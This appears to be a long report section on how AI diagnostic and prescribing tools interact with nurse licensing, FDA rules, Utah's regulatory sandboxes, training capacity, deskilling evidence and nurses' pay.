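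## Rules on who may act on an AI's advice

Suppose the program in the rural clinic lists a kidney infection as the most likely cause of the patient's fever and pain. Someone has to accept the diagnosis and sign a prescription before he can get an antibiotic. Someone also has to bill for the visit and take responsibility for any mistake. In most of the US, the law lets a registered nurse use the program but not act on its result.

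### Where a nurse has to stop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software counts as a medical device, which its maker may need permission to sell. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, software escapes the device rules if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
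3. It supports a health professional's judgment and doesn't replace it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

A program that ranks likely causes from a nurse's notes could meet all four conditions. FDA counts registered nurses and licensed practical nurses, like doctors, as health professionals. It used to treat software that gave a single answer as a device, but now it doesn't plan to enforce its device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

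The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device, partly because people in a hurry tend to accept whatever a machine suggests (automation bias). A program would probably need FDA review if its maker intends it to send patients with suspected appendicitis straight to surgery. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, though the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for some low-risk apps.

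The fourth condition assumes the professional has the time and training to judge the advice. In Nigeria, health workers followed bad advice about laboratory tests almost as often as good advice. A tool could therefore meet the condition by showing its sources and reasoning, even if many nurses couldn't tell when it was wrong. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test their software with users, but it doesn't require a trial of whether nurses can catch errors.

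State law generally lets registered nurses assess patients and report what they find, but not make a medical diagnosis or choose a prescription drug. Nurse practitioners (NPs) can do both, though some states require a doctor's involvement. Better software doesn't change these limits. A Texas law described in an AMA brief, for example, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, but only if they tell the patient and stay within the scope of their licenses.

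A common way around the limit is a standing order, in which a doctor authorizes nurses to treat a specified condition by a fixed procedure. A nurse might test a woman with typical symptoms of a bladder infection and give her a particular antibiotic if the test is positive. The doctor has in effect made the decision in advance. In many states a health system could probably build AI into such orders without a new law. But a fever with pain in the side has too many possible causes, some of them dangerous, to suit a simple procedure.

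Other new laws restrict AI itself. In 2025, Oregon barred AI from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse," and California barred AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI in mental health care. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that more states followed in 2026 with limits on autonomous clinical decisions and requirements to inform patients or get their consent. Limits on autonomous decisions may keep software from replacing nurses, but they don't let nurses do anything new. Title laws protect nurses less, because a company can offer the same chatbot under another name.

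### Who pays for the visit and who pays for a mistake

Medicare pays for an NP's services at 85 percent of a doctor's rate. The clinic can often bill the full rate if the NP is following a treatment plan that a doctor started and still supervises. Medicare thus rewards clinics for keeping a doctor involved, even in states that no longer require it. The lower rate would apply even if AI made an NP as accurate as a doctor. But since the average NP earns half as much as the average doctor, a clinic with enough patients can still profit from hiring NPs.

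Registered nurses can't bill Medicare for a diagnosis. Their work usually earns money only as part of a doctor's or nurse practitioner's service, and the short visits they can handle alone under that clinician's plan bring in roughly a quarter as much as an ordinary follow-up. Medicare pays certified rural health clinics a flat rate per visit, the same for a doctor as for a nurse practitioner, but a visit with only a registered nurse generally doesn't count. So even if a state let registered nurses diagnose with AI, these clinics would generally receive no Medicare payment when a registered nurse saw a patient alone.

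If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient can sue for malpractice. He has to show that the clinician did worse than a reasonably careful one would have in the same position, and that this caused the harm. The nurse's employer usually shares the liability, and a supervising doctor may too. If the nurse went beyond her license, the violation can count against her in court, the state can discipline her, and her insurer may refuse to pay.

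AI could expose a nurse to blame for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often failed to act on justified red alerts. In an American courtroom, a record of an ignored red alert would be useful evidence for the patient's lawyer.

It is less clear when a patient could recover money from the software's maker. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled this, mostly because nobody has asked them to. In 2026, many states introduced bills on liability for harm from AI, but none had passed by midyear, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). For now, the licensed professional and her employer bear most of the risk, even when the software did most of the analysis. A doctor who agrees to supervise several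 nurses with AI also takes on some of that risk, and will probably want to be paid for it.

### Letting a dental hygienist diagnose

Utah is testing a way to give mid-level workers more authority. Since 2024, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, an arrangement lawyers call a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Dentacor* describes a pilot involving a mobile clinic that visits homeless shelters and recovery programs. Dental hygienists clean teeth there, but a dentist normally has to make the diagnosis.

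Under the pilot, a hygienist may diagnose certain conditions if an AI tool that reads the X-rays agrees with her. If they disagree, a dentist decides. She may then carry out only a limited set of procedures. The pilot tests the upgrading claim on a small scale. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), which spoke with the office's director, Zach Boyd, it aims to find out whether hygienists with AI can make some diagnoses without involving a dentist.

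The rule provides more safety if the hygienist judges the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose she and the AI each wrongly identify decay in 10 percent of healthy teeth. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same tooth in 1 percent of healthy teeth. If she always accepts the AI's answer, the figure is 10 percent, and no disagreement reaches the dentist. The true figure would probably lie in between, because their judgments are based on the same X-ray and some of their mistakes would overlap.

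A state could write a similar rule for registered nurses. The rule would list conditions they may treat when the program's advice matches their own judgment, and it would require a doctor on call for the rest. As with Arizona's legal paraprofessionals, the new authority would be narrow, and many of the patients would be people who now go without help. Medicare would also have to start paying for these visits.

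Nurses' unions have worked harder to limit AI than to win this kind of authority. National Nurses United argues that nurses must be free to override software without punishment, because they can see the patient and are accountable for what happens. It also fears that hospitals will use AI to give registered nurses' work to lower-paid staff. That fear is reasonable, since a tool that lets a registered nurse do part of a doctor's job might also let an aide do part of the nurse's. The argument about overriding software also applies to rules like the one for hygienists, because a nurse who may diagnose only when a program agrees has less discretion than an NP.

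### How Britain narrowed a mid-level role

Britain has recently taken authority away from a mid-level role. Physician associates take histories, examine patients and propose treatment under a doctor's supervision, but they can't prescribe. They usually have a science degree and two years of further training. Their numbers grew quickly, and several deaths raised public concern. Emily Chesterton, 30, died of a blood clot in 2022 after a physician associate missed it at two appointments. Her family said she believed she had seen a doctor.

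In November 2024, the government asked Gillian Leng, a doctor and former head of England's medical guidelines body, to review the role and the similar role of anaesthesia associate. According to NHS Employers' *The Leng Review recommendations* (2025), her team surveyed 8,558 frontline staff, held three patient focus groups, commissioned a review of the research and visited hospitals and clinics. Leng admits in *The Leng review* that this gave "only a patchy overview." The studies reviewed were mostly of low quality, and their results were inconclusive. Hill Dickinson's *Redrawing the regulatory lines* reports that Leng found no convincing case that either role was unsafe or ineffective enough to end, and no evidence that the public had widely lost trust in either.

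Leng nonetheless recommended renaming associates "assistants" so that patients don't mistake them for doctors. Leng also recommended that they not see undifferentiated patients, meaning those whose problem nobody has yet identified, except under agreed protocols. Streeting (2025), then the health secretary, accepted all 18 recommendations on the day of publication.

The upgrading claim depends on patients like this. The first person to examine a sore calf has to notice when it may be a blood clot rather than a sprain. AI might have helped with that, since a program can list a clot as a possibility every time. But it wouldn't have helped a patient who didn't know she could ask for a doctor.

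Doctors' groups thought the limits were too weak. In *The Leng Review exposes “catastrophic failures in NHS leadership”* (2025), the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, says the health service expanded these roles without robust evidence that they were safe. Kneale, in *DAUK voices major safety concerns over Leng review recommendations*, objects that the review would let associates take on complex duties after too little extra training, and that it overlooked credible evidence of harm. The associates' own union also opposed the changes, arguing that Leng had restricted its members' work without showing that they did it badly.

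Both objections have some merit because the evidence was inconclusive. Leng in effect required evidence supporting the role before its holders could see new patients. NPs could meet that standard in routine care because they have supporting results from randomized trials. Registered nurses with AI can't meet it yet, because no trial has shown that their patients do as well as doctors' patients. If a state expands nurses' authority before it has such evidence, a few widely reported deaths could lead it to reverse the policy, and nurses who had retrained would bear much of the loss.

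### Letting the AI prescribe

The other approach lets software act without a nurse. In January 2026, Utah announced that software from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract. A patient confirms his identity and answers a chatbot's questions about his health. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor.

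Three more companies have since received permission to use AI to prescribe under similar terms. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the most ambitious of these pilots, in which Nolla Health's software starts new treatments. Another company, August AI, is allowed to renew routine prescriptions but had not begun by early October.

| Company | What the AI may do | Checks at first | Checks later |
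|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs for chronic conditions | A doctor approves 250 refills in each group of drugs | Pharmacists can refer any refill to a doctor |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | A doctor approves 250 requests and must agree with over 98% | A doctor reviews the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Start creams and gels for acne that isn't severe | Doctors approve every prescription for 100 patients | A doctor reviews prescriptions daily for the next 500 patients, then samples them weekly |

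None of these systems has a license. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every prescription goes out under the name and license of a doctor, who may have approved it only by setting the procedure the AI follows. Legally, this resembles a standing order carried out by software instead of a nurse. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money for claims, and patients keep their usual right to sue. Under these rules, patients may be better protected than they would be with a nurse who uses ordinary diagnostic software, though no court has tested the arrangement.

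In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, doctors would disagree with about 22 of every 250 recommended renewals, whereas Legion's contract allows at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous mistake, since doctors also disagree with one another. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 refills, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases.

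In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic program because automatic drug renewals can miss side effects and interactions. The board's head told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The board now has a working group that reviews proposed pilots.

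Federal law is a harder problem for the companies. Utah can waive its own rules but not the FDA's, and the FDA treats software that advises patients directly as a device. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Federal law also requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed by the state to prescribe. A federal bill, H.R. 238, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill has been in committee since January 2025, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). If it passed, an AI that met both conditions could sign a prescription that a registered nurse using the same AI could not.

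Some state legislators want to go further and license AI as a provider of care. An Iowa bill would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" (Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026)), and an Idaho bill would create a similar license and a liability waiver. The Iowa bill follows a conservative think tank's model, Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), which argues that AI should advance through supervised practice, as nurse practitioners did. The model bill would also create billing codes for AI and require a supermajority vote for any rule that narrowed what AI may do.

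Nurse practitioners (NPs) never had such protection, and had to win their authority state by state over decades. The comparison is also weak because NPs make their mistakes separately, while a flaw in one AI system can affect every patient it treats until somebody notices. But the company can correct that flaw everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the mistakes of 300,000 NPs.

In 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three colleagues proposed a stricter form of licensing, summarized by Penn LDI, in which boards could put an AI system on probation or revoke its license. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the AI had only a restricted license, and liability would shift to the developer as the AI became more independent. That shift would put the cost of errors on the company best able to prevent them. Bressman opposes Utah's program, which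 he calls "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

In 2018, the FDA authorized an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without needing a clinician to interpret them. Medicare pays for the test, and the maker carries malpractice insurance. Taking the photographs requires only a few hours' training, so the system creates little expert work for nurses.

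Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that someone with health care training should check the AI, especially while the models are so new. A nurse would fit that description, but Tibben also objected to the lack of physician oversight.

The companies' best argument is that many patients have no clinician to see. About one in three Americans live where health care is hard to get, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI will matter most when it helps people who would otherwise go without care. For someone about to run out of blood pressure pills, a refill from an imperfect AI may well be safer than no refill. Nolla limits the risk by restricting its software to treatments approved in advance, and it reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the recommendations.

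Patient advocates want access too, but some don't trust AI prescription renewals as a way to provide it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called Utah's program dangerous and urged FDA to protect the role of human clinicians in prescribing. Having a nurse check each patient's blood pressure and side effects before the AI renewed a drug would answer part of that objection, but the check would cost far more than the $4 that Doctronic charged for a refill when the pilot began.

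## Training, entry and the loss of practice

The country's 3.4 million registered nurses would be the obvious people to start with if every state let them diagnose with AI. They already know how to examine a patient and give drugs safely. An office clerk who had lost a job to AI would first have to become a nurse. Putting the thesis into practice would therefore require fairly short training for people already in health care and much longer training for everyone else.

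### How long the paths take

Gottlieb and colleagues describe the usual paths in the US.

| Occupation | Usual training | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aide | High school and a certificate | Weeks to months |
| Licensed practical nurse | Certificate | 1 year |
| Registered nurse | Associate's or bachelor's degree | 2 to 4 years |
| Nurse practitioner | Nursing degree, work as a registered nurse, then a master's or doctorate | About 7 years |
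| Physician | Bachelor's degree, medical school, residency and sometimes a fellowship | 11 to 15 years |

The length of training doesn't fully explain why American registered nurses can't diagnose. Kenya's clinical officers diagnose patients after a three-year diploma, which is shorter than a bachelor's degree in nursing. Their diploma teaches diagnosis, while American nursing degrees mostly teach students to assess, monitor and care for patients whom somebody else diagnoses. A months-long course on diagnosing common illnesses with AI might therefore prepare an experienced nurse for a narrow role like the one Utah is testing for dental hygienists.

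Sending nurses through the existing graduate programs would take much longer. Suppose a tenth of registered nurses, or about 338,000 people, wanted to become NPs. Master's and practice doctorate programs in nursing have about 192,000 students. If each stays for two to three years, the programs produce at most 64,000 to 96,000 graduates a year. Training that tenth would take three and a half to five years, even if the programs admitted nobody else. It would actually take longer, because many students attend part-time and some are preparing for management, teaching or research.

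### Where nursing schools run short

Nursing schools already turn away many qualified applicants. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's annual survey found that schools rejected 93,176 qualified applications in 2025, about 11 percent of all they received (*Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels*, 2026). Some 75,000 of these were for bachelor's programs that train new nurses, and nearly 17,000 were for graduate programs. The survey counts applications, so a student rejected by three schools and accepted by a fourth adds three to the total. The number of people who got no place at all is therefore smaller, but the survey doesn't measure it.

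Nursing schools are still growing. Enrollment in bachelor's programs for new nurses rose by 7.6 percent in 2025, to about 283,000, and enrollment in master's programs rose by 6.8 percent. But applications to the bachelor's programs rose by 17 percent, so interest is growing much faster than the number of places.

Schools say they lack clinical placements, teachers, classrooms and money. In a clinical placement, students look after real patients in a hospital or clinic while a working clinician, called a preceptor, supervises them. Preceptors treat fewer patients while they teach, and the student may then take a job with a competitor. Hospitals therefore have little reason to offer as many placements as the country needs. Several states, including Colorado and Georgia, now give preceptors tax breaks.

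Nursing schools are short of teachers partly because teaching pays less than advanced practice. According to AACN's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet*, nurses in advanced practice roles earn a median of $134,920, while a nursing professor with a master's degree earns $82,762 on average. The share of nursing faculty aged 65 or over rose from 17 percent in 2017 to 34 percent in 2024. If AI made advanced practice more lucrative, even fewer nurses would choose to teach, which could slow the training that nurses need to do expert work with AI.

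AACN lobbies for federal money for nursing schools, which gives it a reason to stress these problems. About 7.2 percent of full-time faculty posts were vacant in 2025, slightly below the ten-year average of 7.6 percent, so the shortage is chronic but doesn't seem to be getting worse. AACN also counts nearly 17,000 vacant places in graduate programs, which is close to the number of graduate applications that schools rejected. If both figures are right, part of the problem is that the vacant places are in the wrong cities or specialties.

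### Who can borrow for a nursing degree

Until 2026, American graduate students could borrow the full cost of a degree from the federal government. Congress ended that in a tax law passed in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Graduate Student Loan Cap Rules Finalized As Is* (2026) reports that students in "professional" programs can now borrow up to $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Other graduate students can borrow up to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total. For most nurses, the annual limit matters more than the total, because three years of borrowing at the lower limit comes to only $61,500.

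The Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education* (2026), the rule that put the limits into effect, counted medicine, law and nine other fields as professional, but not nursing. Groups representing NPs, therapists and others sued. In June, a federal judge blocked the part of the definition that excluded those professions, calling it "misguided," according to ABC News' *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (2026).

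For now, Federal Student Aid's *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026) lists master's degrees and practice doctorates in nursing as professional degrees, and NASFAA's *Professional Degree Program Definition Timeline* (2026) shows that they were still listed in mid-August. But the Department of Education is fighting in court to restore its own definition, and it has suggested that schools may want to apply the lower loan limits in the meantime. A nurse who starts a three-year program now can't be sure how much she can borrow in the third year.

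The temporary list leaves out the PhD in nursing, according to AACN's *Federal Court Blocks Department of Education Definition of Professional Degree*. Four-fifths of vacant faculty posts require or prefer a doctorate, and enrollment in nursing PhD programs has already fallen by about a fifth since 2013.

The Department of Education's case for the loan limits has some force. Its *Myth vs. Fact* notes that 80 percent of the nursing workforce has no graduate degree, so the limits don't affect most nurses. Officials also expect the limits to bring down tuition. In 2023, the economists Sandra Black, Lesley Turner and Jeffrey Denning found that after Congress expanded graduate loans in 2006, prices rose at the programs most affected, and they saw no sign that more people got access to graduate school. Many graduate nursing degrees cost less than the lower limit, although training in nurse anesthesia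 can cost more than $100,000.

But the fifth of nurses who do have graduate degrees includes those who diagnose and those who teach. Even if tuition eventually falls, students who enroll before then will have to cover the difference. They may not be able to get private loans to do so. *Nowhere to turn* (Krupnick, 2026) reports that many lenders are wary of fields that may not lead to high earnings. That should be less of a problem for students training as NPs, who earn well, than for those entering lower-paid health professions.

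### Whether AI can shorten training

Some of what students learn is information that software can supply in seconds, such as the usual dose of a drug or the diseases that cause a rash. Students also learn skills that take practice. A nurse can read a description of a heart murmur but has to listen to many hearts to recognize one. Nurses also need practice to feel a swollen liver or tell a family bad news.

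Judging a program's advice falls somewhere in between. The program can suggest a possibility the nurse hadn't thought of, but she has to know whether it fits her patient. The health workers in Nigeria had trouble with that step.

AI might save little of the time it takes to train a doctor. The shortest path takes 11 years, of which students spend about two on the basic medical sciences and at least five on supervised work with patients. Even if AI made the two years of science unnecessary, which is unlikely, training would still take nine years. AI would save the most time in courses that consist largely of facts and rules, and clinical training has comparatively few such courses.

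Some programs have changed their length or content, though not because of AI. In 2022, the national standards for nurse practitioner programs raised the minimum amount of supervised patient care from 500 to 750 hours, or about 19 full-time weeks. Some medical schools now offer three-year degrees, mainly by cutting vacations and electives. Nursing schools run accelerated programs of 11 to 18 months for people who already have a degree in another subject.

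Simulation can replace some practice with real patients. In 2014, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing published a trial of 666 nursing students at ten schools. Some students spent up to half of their clinical hours in simulations, with mannequins or actors as patients. They did about as well on the licensing examination and in their supervisors' ratings as students who had spent nearly all of those hours with real patients. AI can play a patient in conversation at very low cost, so it might do more to ease the shortage of placements than to shorten the course. However, the schools in the trial had well-trained staff to run the simulations and discuss them with students afterwards, and nursing schools are also short of teachers.

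AI might also help people learn faster while they work. The evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. Software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who trained with such software later did better unaided than doctors who had trained without it. But the study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the difference.

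A larger Norwegian study found no lasting benefit, and neither did Google's trial with junior patent lawyers. The results for Kenyan clinical officers are more hopeful, because their first drafts triggered fewer red alerts over the months. The results may differ because the Kenyan tool criticized what the officers had already written, whereas colonoscopy software marks suspected polyps while the doctor is still looking.

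### Losing a skill by relying on AI

People who already have a skill may lose it if software does the work for them. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centers by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. After the centers introduced AI detection software, doctors used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

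A drop of six percentage points in three months is large, and the 19 doctors were all experienced. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or the workload may also have affected detection. The doctors may have used AI for the patients they were most worried about, which would leave healthier patients in the group without it. After adjusting for some differences between patients, the researchers still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69), but they could adjust only for what the centers had recorded.

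Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the same effect in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters.

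| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, their odds of finding a growth were almost the same as at the start, once adjusted for differences between patients. Their unadjusted figure was higher in that last phase, but the patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make growths more common. The experienced doctors neither gained from the software nor clearly lost anything afterwards. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

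The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once a doctor works unaided again. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since it didn't help them, and so their unaided skill never declined. The Norwegian study also had only 13 doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

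A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for about three years after they got the software and found no decline in their performance on colonoscopies done without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the weaker ones did not. But doctors also improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Even if the loss is only temporary, it would matter to a nurse who uses AI every day. She would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, and at her weakest when the software was down or wrong. Nurses who learned to diagnose with AI from the beginning might never acquire the unaided skill. However, these studies tested how well people spot things on a screen, and skills such as taking a history or weighing several possible diagnoses may hold up better or worse.

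Airlines have had a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. A clinic could ask nurses to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the program's, or to work without the program one day a month. Either would take extra time, and patients might reasonably object to being seen on the day without AI.

### Junior work as a way of learning

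Automation can also prevent people from becoming experts. Most experts learned their work by doing the simpler parts of it for years. If AI does those parts, employers have less reason to hire beginners.

Suppose a profession has 100 juniors, who take ten years to learn the work, and 300 seniors, who then practice for 30 years. Each year employers hire ten juniors, ten existing juniors become seniors, and ten seniors retire. Then AI starts doing half of the junior work, and employers hire only five juniors a year. For ten years the number of seniors stays the same, because the juniors already in training keep moving up. After that the number falls by five a year, until only 150 seniors remain 40 years after the change. When employers notice that experts are scarce, they will need another ten years to train more.

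AI could also prevent the shortage. If it helped juniors learn in five years what used to take ten, the remaining 50 junior positions would still produce ten seniors a year. Or AI might let each senior do twice as much work, so 150 seniors would be enough. The outcome depends on whether people learn faster with AI, and the evidence on that is weak.

Employers can't be relied on to protect training for its own sake. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2025) models how workers pass on tacit knowledge to beginners on the job. In his model, firms automate more early-career work than is best for society. The firm saves a beginner's salary now, while much of the loss falls later on the people who never learned and the employers who would have hired them. Hospitals that offer too few clinical placements are responding to the same incentive.

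In another model, from *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics*, the effect of cheaper automation depends on how much people learn at work. Where they learn a lot, it makes the economy better off, partly by increasing what they learn. Where they learn little, it can push the economy into a trap in which too few people build skills. The model's ideal policy includes a tax on the profits from automation.

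Employment of beginners in office work seems to be falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) finds that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it rose by about 10 percent in the rest. The pattern remains when the researchers account for remote work, which others have blamed for it. But it weakens when they account for education, and the two groups had begun to diverge somewhat before ChatGPT was released.

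Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and had been a junior employee there in the 1990s. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI could do 95 percent of his junior job, which was mostly tracking data and drafting memos and speeches. It could not do the chair's job of briefing the president and testifying to Congress. Furman credits the junior job with making him who he is, yet he would now choose AI over most of the staff. In a survey of workers described in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, a majority also agreed that routine junior tasks build the skills for advanced work.

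Nursing is better protected, because a new nurse's work is largely physical. Hospitals will still need people to turn patients and give injections, and most NP programs require at least a year of such work. But that year teaches diagnosis only if nurses keep assessing patients themselves. A new nurse who mainly followed software's instructions could finish it with little more judgment than before. Paralegals are more exposed, because they learn by searching documents and drafting routine letters, which AI does well.

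### Who can move into these jobs

In *Workforce in motion*, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that roughly 11 million Americans might have to change occupation over the next decade, within a range of 6 to 16 million (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). It also estimates that about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. Only one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining and no loss of pay, and almost half face large skill gaps, lower wages or a need for extra credentials.

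These figures are projections from a consultancy's model rather than observed counts. The 85 percent also combines credentials that the law requires, such as a nursing license, with degrees that employers merely prefer. Employers can drop a preference at any time, but only a legislature or a licensing board can change a legal requirement.

Nursing is one of the better choices for people who can get in. A large community college in California once had so many qualified applicants for its nursing program that it admitted them by lottery. In 2020, the economist Michel Grosz compared the lottery's winners with its losers and found that enrolling raised earnings by 44 percent. Retraining pays less on average. In a 2005 study of displaced workers in Washington State, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that a year of community college raised later earnings by about 9 percent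 for men and 13 percent for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

The difficulty is getting through the training. Suppose a 45-year-old clerk earning $45,000 stops work for three years to complete the required science courses and an associate's degree in nursing. She gives up $135,000 in wages and pays tuition. If she then earns the median nurse's $93,600, her higher pay makes up the lost wages in a little under three years. That is a good investment for someone with savings or a partner's income, but many clerks have neither. Going on to become an NP would take her into her fifties.

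Few of the men who lost factory jobs moved into health care. Roughly one in eight registered nurses is now a man, and according to Gottlieb and colleagues, men's share of nursing jobs has grown by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1980. At that pace, men would need nearly two centuries to make up half of the profession. AI may speed up this growth if it eliminates office jobs that men hold.

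Nursing has also become harder to enter without a degree. The share of nurses with at least a bachelor's degree has risen by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 1980, or around 30 points in all. Office workers with a degree in another subject can take an accelerated program after completing the required science courses. Those without a degree need at least two years of training, and many hospitals would still prefer to hire someone with a bachelor's.

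## Who captures the gain

If a diagnostic program lets a nurse see five patients in the time four used to take, she might earn more or her patients might pay less. Her employer, the patients' insurers and the company that sells the program could also take a share of the gain. The split depends mostly on how many other people can now do the same work and how many more patients want it.

### A worked example

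Suppose that *S* nurses diagnose common illnesses and each handles *a* visits, so that together they provide *aS*. Patients want *K* × price^(−*e*) visits, where *K* is the level of demand and *e* is its elasticity. Assume for now that the software is free and that competition leaves clinics no profit. The price of a visit is then what the clinic pays the nurse for it, *w*/*a*. When patients want as many visits as the nurses provide,

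*aS* = *K* × (*w*/*a*)^(−*e*)

Solving for pay gives

*w* = (*K* × *a*^(*e* − 1) / *S*)^(1/*e*)

Pay, price, *a*, *S* and *K* all start at 1. AI then raises *a* to 1.25. The elasticity is 1.5 except in the last row.

| What else happens | Nurses' pay | Price of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody new can enter the job | Up 7.7% | Down 14% |
| The number of nurses grows by 11.8% | No change | Down 20% |
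| The number of nurses doubles | Down 32% | Down 46% |
| Demand grows by half as patients leave doctors, and the number of nurses grows by a quarter | Up 22% | Down 3% |
| Nobody new can enter the job, and the elasticity is only 0.5 | Down 20% | Down 36% |

With no new nurses entering the field, the existing ones can provide 25 percent more visits, but patients will take that many only if the price falls by 14 percent. Each nurse then earns less per visit but 7.7 percent more in total. Patients gain more than nurses do, because the lower price saves them 14 percent on the visits they were already buying.

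If the number of nurses doubles, the price of an appointment has to fall by 46 percent before patients fill all the new ones, and each nurse earns about a third less. Easier entry has this effect in Autor and Thompson's expertise model. The newcomers may still be pleased, since an aide who used to earn half a nurse's pay would get a 36 percent raise by becoming a nurse.

If the number of nurses grows by 11.8 percent, the added competition cancels the pay gain from working faster. The number of US nurse practitioners (NPs) recently grew by 53 percent in five years, and at that pace 11.8 percent growth would take just about 16 months. Pay for NPs and similar workers rose between 2010 and 2022 only because demand grew faster than their numbers.

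Nurses gain the most when patients also switch to them from doctors, because they can then fill their appointments at almost the old price. The extra patients would have raised pay by 13 percent even without AI, so in this example nurses gain more from taking over doctors' work than from working faster. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) finds signs of such a switch. When states let nurse practitioners (NPs) practice independently, patients with several chronic conditions visit NPs more than doctors. Diagnoses of common chronic diseases also increase, so some of the new demand may come from people whose illness was previously undiagnosed.

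With an elasticity of 0.5, patients want few extra visits even at a much lower price. Nurses compete for the available visits until their pay has fallen by 20 percent or, more realistically, clinics employ fewer nurses. This is a serious risk in health care, because a RAND Corporation experiment with American families in the 1970s and early 1980s put the elasticity of demand for medical care at only about 0.2. But that figure covers all the care a family uses. Demand for nurses' visits should be more elastic, because patients can switch to them from doctors.

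### What independence did to nurses' and doctors' pay

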